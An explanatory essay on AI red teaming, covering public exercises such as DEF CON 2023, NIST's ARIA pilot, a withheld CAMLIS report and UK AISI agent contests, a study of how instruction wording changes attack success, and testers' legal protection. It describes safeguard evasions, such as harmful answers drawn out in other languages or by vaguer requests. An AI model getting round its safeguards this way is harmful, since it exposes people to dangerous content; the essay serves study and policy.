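*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and a partner group, traces red teaming to military war games and to the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles. An older ancestor is the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed to argue against making someone a saint. Each gave someone the job of finding faults in a plan that others wanted to go ahead.

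Computer security adopted the method with help from hackers, whom companies and governments had mostly treated as criminals and threatened in the 1980s. In 1998 the US Senate invited a hacker group called L0pht to testify about weak security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws through "bug bounty" programmes. Security professionals also learned to distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, which looks for ways into a particular system. A penetration tester might find a server that nobody has updated. A red team examines the whole organisation, so it might also phone the help desk, pose as a new employee and ask for a password.

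Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and had it look for offensive and false content as well as security holes. In 2022, Google DeepMind used one language model to write attacks on another, and OpenAI asked outside experts to look for bias and disinformation in an image generator. Anthropic paid crowdworkers that year to make a chatbot misbehave and let them judge what counted as harmful. AI developers were already using red teams to look for bias before governments adopted the method.

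Some security specialists dislike this wider use of "red teaming". One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the security community gets "really salty" when people apply the term to work on fairness or transparency. Another, who had worked on red teams, said much of the new activity was "just scanning for normal things" that developers should have checked before release. The dispute is partly about professional territory, but the second complaint is sound. To learn whether a model rates women's CVs lower, testers need a large, balanced sample of CVs more than an ingenious attacker.

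### How an expert test differs from a public one

A test for weapons capability usually measures how much a model adds to what people could find out without it. For an early example, published in January 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 people with biology doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered questions about the steps in making a biological threat, and specialists marked the answers out of ten. With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher and the students' was 0.25 points higher, differences small enough to be due to chance. These results can't be used to judge today's far stronger models, but testers still use the design.

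A finding in such a test is a difference between two averages. In a cyber test, it is usually a completed task, such as a capture-the-flag challenge, which a computer can check. The developer and any government agency involved see the result first and decide together how much of it to make public.

The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, 2,244 people each had 50 minutes with a language model that the organisers chose at random. They could attempt 21 challenges, such as getting the model to reveal credit card details, explain how to stalk someone or make a discriminatory statement. Michigan Public (2023) describes a board like that of the TV quiz *Jeopardy!*, with 20 points for getting a model to make false claims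 about a historical political figure or event.

At DEF CON, a finding was a single conversation in which the model did something it should not. This way of scoring comes from hacking contests and suits security problems, because a criminal needs only one method that works. It suits bias and false information less well. If a contestant gets a false claim about a president after 40 minutes of trying, the organisers learn that the failure is possible, but not how often a pupil doing homework would encounter it. The organisers did look for discrimination, but their method could not measure how common it was.

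### What the public exercises found

| Exercise | People | Systems | What they looked for | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 | Models from eight developers | Bias, false claims, private data, security flaws | To the companies first, then public |
| NIST's ARIA pilot, autumn 2024 | 457 enrolled | Seven applications | TV spoilers, unsuitable recipes, invented travel facts | Public report, November 2025 |
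| CAMLIS conference, October 2024 | About 40 | Four companies' systems | Six kinds of risk from a standard list | No federal report |
| Singapore, late 2024 | Over 350 | Four models | Stereotypes about social groups | Public report, 2025 |
| UK AISI and Gray Swan, spring 2025 | At least 1,000 | 22 models | 44 harmful actions by AI agents | Public totals and a research paper |
| Singapore, 2026 | Over 80 | AI applications | Leaks of private data | Public observations |

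The Biden administration backed the DEF CON event. The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) says the organisers based it on the risks in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and in NIST's guide to managing AI risks. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, a release from the organisers, adds that 220 community college students took part. The participants held 17,469 conversations, nearly eight each.

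The companies were to receive the data first so that they could improve their models, and the public would get a full report later, which is the usual order in computer security. Staff of Cohere and Google, two of the developers whose models were tested, helped write the report, and companies could review the text in advance. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the writers' assurance that their analysis was independent. In June 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, released the conversations as an open dataset, so outsiders can check the analysis.

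The following year's event was closer to professional security work. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that participants practised reporting flaws in one model instead of hunting for single prompts that would draw embarrassing answers from several. They used Inspect, free software from Britain's AISI.

NIST took a different approach in its ARIA pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Any adult living in the United States could join the red team online. NIST (2025) published the instructions in appendices to the report. Red teamers had to make a chatbot reveal the plot of a television series, suggest food the user could not eat, or confidently give false travel information, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu.

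In these harmless tasks, plot spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and unsuitable recipes represented risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. Because the tasks are harmless, anyone can take part and NIST can publish everything. But developers train their models specifically to withhold weapons information, so a model that reveals the ending of *Friends* may still refuse to help with a nerve agent. Suggesting an unsuitable recipe, such as one containing nuts, is also very different from racial discrimination.

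NIST used a wider definition of failure than usual, in which a chatbot broke the rules if it released forbidden content or withheld content the user was allowed to have. A meal planner that refused to give any recipe would fail NIST's test, although a refusal is normally a good result in a test for weapons capability.

Seven annotators then judged 508 conversations, which included ordinary use and fixed sets of questions as well as attacks. Deciding what counted as a failure was hard even when the subject was spoilers or recipes. Annotators considered whether a chatbot had broken a rule in 741 judgements, and in 111 of them they could not tell.

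NIST also published example scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

| Application | Fixed questions | Red team | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing applications with one another, but for each application it took the highest score, meaning the worst, as the overall result. That score came from the red team only for the travel planner. The TV guide scored worse with ordinary users than with the red team, and the meal planner scored worst on eight scripted questions about hamburgers and hot dogs. A practitioner complained to Singh's team that "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," and the pilot, though small, supports that complaint.

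Because testers cannot spot an insult they do not understand, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together experts on language, culture and AI from nine Asian countries in November 2024 to look for stereotypes about groups in their own societies. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports more than 1,000 successful prompts from that event, in English and regional languages. An online round followed in December, and Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 350 participants in total.

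In 2026 IMDA switched the focus of its red teaming challenge from bias to data leaks (IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026)). This moved the challenge closer to security, but in Nissenbaum's technical sense. IMDA still published what it learned. Its staff told GovInsider that safeguards which seem robust in English "can quietly fail" when users switch to another language, script or regional slang (GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*).

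### The federal report that did not appear

The third exercise in the table took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account. Humane Intelligence drew the red team from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot and divided it into two groups. They attacked AI products that four companies had volunteered, and also judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red teams. The organisers name NIST as their partner in the ARIA pilot but describe their CAMLIS partner only as an "undisclosed" part of the US government.

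The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, identifies the event as part of NIST's ARIA programme. About 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards in two days. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The testers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

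Officials finished a report but did not publish it, to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been "very difficult" under Biden. One participant suspected the cause was hostility to diversity work. Another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

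All of this rests on anonymous sources, and the theories don't fit together well. If officials acted because a new administration was coming in, they may have been guessing at its wishes rather than following an order. Under Trump, NIST published the ARIA pilot report in November 2025, with instructions that mention "harmful bias", and a planning manual for similar evaluations in September 2026. So the new administration did not stop all such work, although a report about television spoilers is easier to release than one about terrorist recruitment.

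None of the accounts gives concern about helping attackers as the reason for withholding the CAMLIS report. That would have been a respectable reason to withhold part of it, especially as Llama is an open model, but it would not apply to the criticism of NIST's categories, which companies using the NIST guide would have wanted to read. Officials have given no public reason that anyone could challenge. When they withheld the framework on testing models before release, they at least had to list the records and name a legal exemption for each.

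### Do the instructions change what a red team finds?

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether the wording of a red team's task affects its results. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, Cornell Tech and Google, drew on a well-known finding in psychology that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

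One review covered 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on software. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, the expertise required and whether they defined harm. Some told testers only to make the AI "behave badly", while others named one risk and divided it into subcategories. The time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Two teams testing the same system for the same kind of harm could therefore receive almost entirely different instructions. Some reports mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

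For the experiment, the researchers took instructions from five real red-teaming exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, Britain's AISI and the Korean university KAIST. A language model rewrote each set to focus on one of three harms: physical harm, psychological harm, or harm to autonomy, meaning people's control over their decisions, identity or work. It described each harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions in all. For physical harm, the broadest version used only that phrase, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest specified steps for making the poison ricin.

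The model GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks from each set. A standard program then refined every attack by trying it, reading the answer and rewriting the prompt. Each attack went to five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable answers. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Only the instructions and the target varied.

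| Harm in the instructions | Broad | Medium | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Naming a physical harm more precisely made attacks less successful. The effect was strongest on GLM-5.2, where the success rate fell from 13.9 percent to about 5 percent. The researchers' explanation is that a request for ricin triggers the model's safeguards, while a vaguer request may not. An official who reads only the ricin results would overestimate the model's safety.

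Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7 percent, against 14.4 percent without them) and less often when they included definitions of harm (15.1 percent, against 18.7 percent without them). Success rates were higher with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones.

The researchers compared these effects using a statistical model of the odds that an attack succeeds. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds by about 1.31, and a typical change in the harm testers were asked to look for multiplied them by about 1.24. If attacks succeed 15 percent of the time, the first change would raise the rate to about 19 percent and the second to about 18 percent. The choice of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. Neither effect is huge, and all the factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation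 in results.

The experiment has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They set the harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other differences between those texts could explain the apparent effects of the examples and definitions. One model judged every answer. The target models were fairly small or compressed, though the main patterns appeared again when the researchers used a leading commercial model as attacker and as target. No people served as testers, and a person might read the instructions more sensibly than software does. The statistical analysis also treats attacks written from the same instructions as largely separate evidence, although there were only 45 sets of instructions, so it probably overstates how certain the results are.

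The word "framing" also poses a difficulty, because in the psychological experiments the options stayed the same and only their description changed. Asking for psychological instead of physical harm changes the question itself, so a different answer isn't surprising. The effects of examples and length are closer to framing in that sense, but those are the features the researchers did not assign at random.

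The simpler result is more useful for policy. A red team reports on the harms in its instructions, so a low count may reflect the instructions as much as the model. The experiment did not include discrimination or cyberattacks, so it doesn't show how much a government would miss by testing for one and not the other. But it gives a strong reason to publish the instructions along with the results. Where the exact text would help attackers, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing features such as its length, subject and use of examples. Even an agency with a classified cyber benchmark could do this for some of its tests.

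### Security theatre, and who should do the testing

Two years earlier, some of the same researchers were more critical. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, found that exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what they tested, who did the testing and which decisions the results informed. It concluded that offering red teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer.

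They accepted that companies may use red teaming well privately, but objected to vague public promises about it. At DEF CON, for example, no rule specified what a company had to do if thousands of strangers broke its model. Governments have since tied some tests to decisions. EU law requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, and in the United States a high score on the classified benchmark can lead to a government review before release. This addresses the complaint about decisions, but outsiders can't see enough of the American process to judge whether it addresses the other complaints.

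Singh and colleagues are more concerned with who does the testing. They interviewed 26 people and attended three public events, and they ask whether the public in these exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Participants see a model only after a company has built it, so they can report its faults but had no say in its purpose. The researchers want red teams to examine the organisation behind a model and the society that will use it, starting from harms people meet in everyday life. They disclose a shared interest in harms such as stereotyping and false information. Their proposal would also be demanding for companies, which would have to admit outsiders before they had a product to show them.

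Some capabilities can't be tested in public. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. A tester without a security clearance isn't allowed to learn whether a chatbot's answer about a warhead is correct, and could only report that it sounded convincing. Biological questions raise a similar problem, because if a crowd of testers found a working method, many people would then know how to cause harm.

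Secret testing can still produce something that people without clearances can use. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's Claude models. In 2025 it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's engineers were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for dangerous conversations, which gives customers some protection without making the secrets public.

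The argument for cleared experts is much weaker outside nuclear and biological weapons. In spring 2025 Britain's AISI and the company Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents for a month. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes (about 3.4 percent), and paid $171,800 in prizes. The organisers hid the models' names during the contest so that contestants could not target a particular company. CAISI has since worked with Gray Swan on a similar competition, described in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Both institutes have security missions, and both evidently thought that a crowd would find attacks their own staff had missed.

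Local knowledge can help with security as well as bias. The weakness in Llama concerned terrorism, but an expert with a security clearance who spoke only English would have missed it. Teams chosen for their technical skill will find different weaknesses in the same model than teams chosen for their languages, so a government worried about terrorists has good reason to want both.

### The legal risk for outside testers

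Anyone who tests a company's model without an invitation may be breaking its terms of use. Feffer and colleagues emailed several leading companies for permission to attack their closed models and received no reply, so they left those models out. They had permission to test one commercial family and otherwise used models with public weights, though some licences for such models also forbid these tests. A researcher who tests without permission may lose her account or face a lawsuit. In the United States she may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation.

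American law protects people who look for security flaws more than people who look for discrimination. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines as looking for a security flaw or vulnerability. That covers someone who finds a way to steal applicants' data from a hiring system, but it may not cover someone who checks whether the system marks down older applicants. Copyright law has a similar gap. It bans getting around the digital locks on software, with an exception for security research, and in October 2024 officials refused to add an exception for research into bias and other faults in AI. They reasoned that the companies' own terms were a bigger obstacle to researchers than copyright law.

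The courts have reduced the criminal risk for both groups. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create false profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal judge held that breaking a site's terms would not by itself make this a crime under the computer fraud law. But a company can still end most studies by closing the account.

In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which companies would promise neither to sue researchers who test their models in good faith nor to suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The main objection is that a company sees only the prompts, and a researcher's request for a nerve agent recipe looks the same as a terrorist's. The proposal would let universities or another independent body vet researchers beforehand, so that the company doesn't have to guess who is acting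 in good faith and can't pick only the researchers it likes.

By 2026 researchers had some protection, but it depended heavily on the company. In January HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, published a standard promise that those firms can adopt to authorise good-faith AI research on their systems. Developers' own programmes have tended to focus on the gravest dangers. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a prompt that would defeat all its biological safeguards, but it chose the participants and required them to keep their findings confidential. Britain's legal defence for testing models for child abuse images likewise covers only organisations that a minister has authorised.

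The EU's code of practice goes further by requiring companies that sign its safety chapter to give some independent evaluators free access to their models. The companies may not retaliate against these evaluators in court or by cutting off their access, even if they publish what they find. Evaluators must, among other conditions, leave users' private data alone and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. But this protection covers only research on systemic risks, and the code lets a company decide that discrimination by its model is not one. A researcher who wants to test a model for bias in hiring might therefore have to persuade the company that such bias is a systemic risk before she is allowed to do so.
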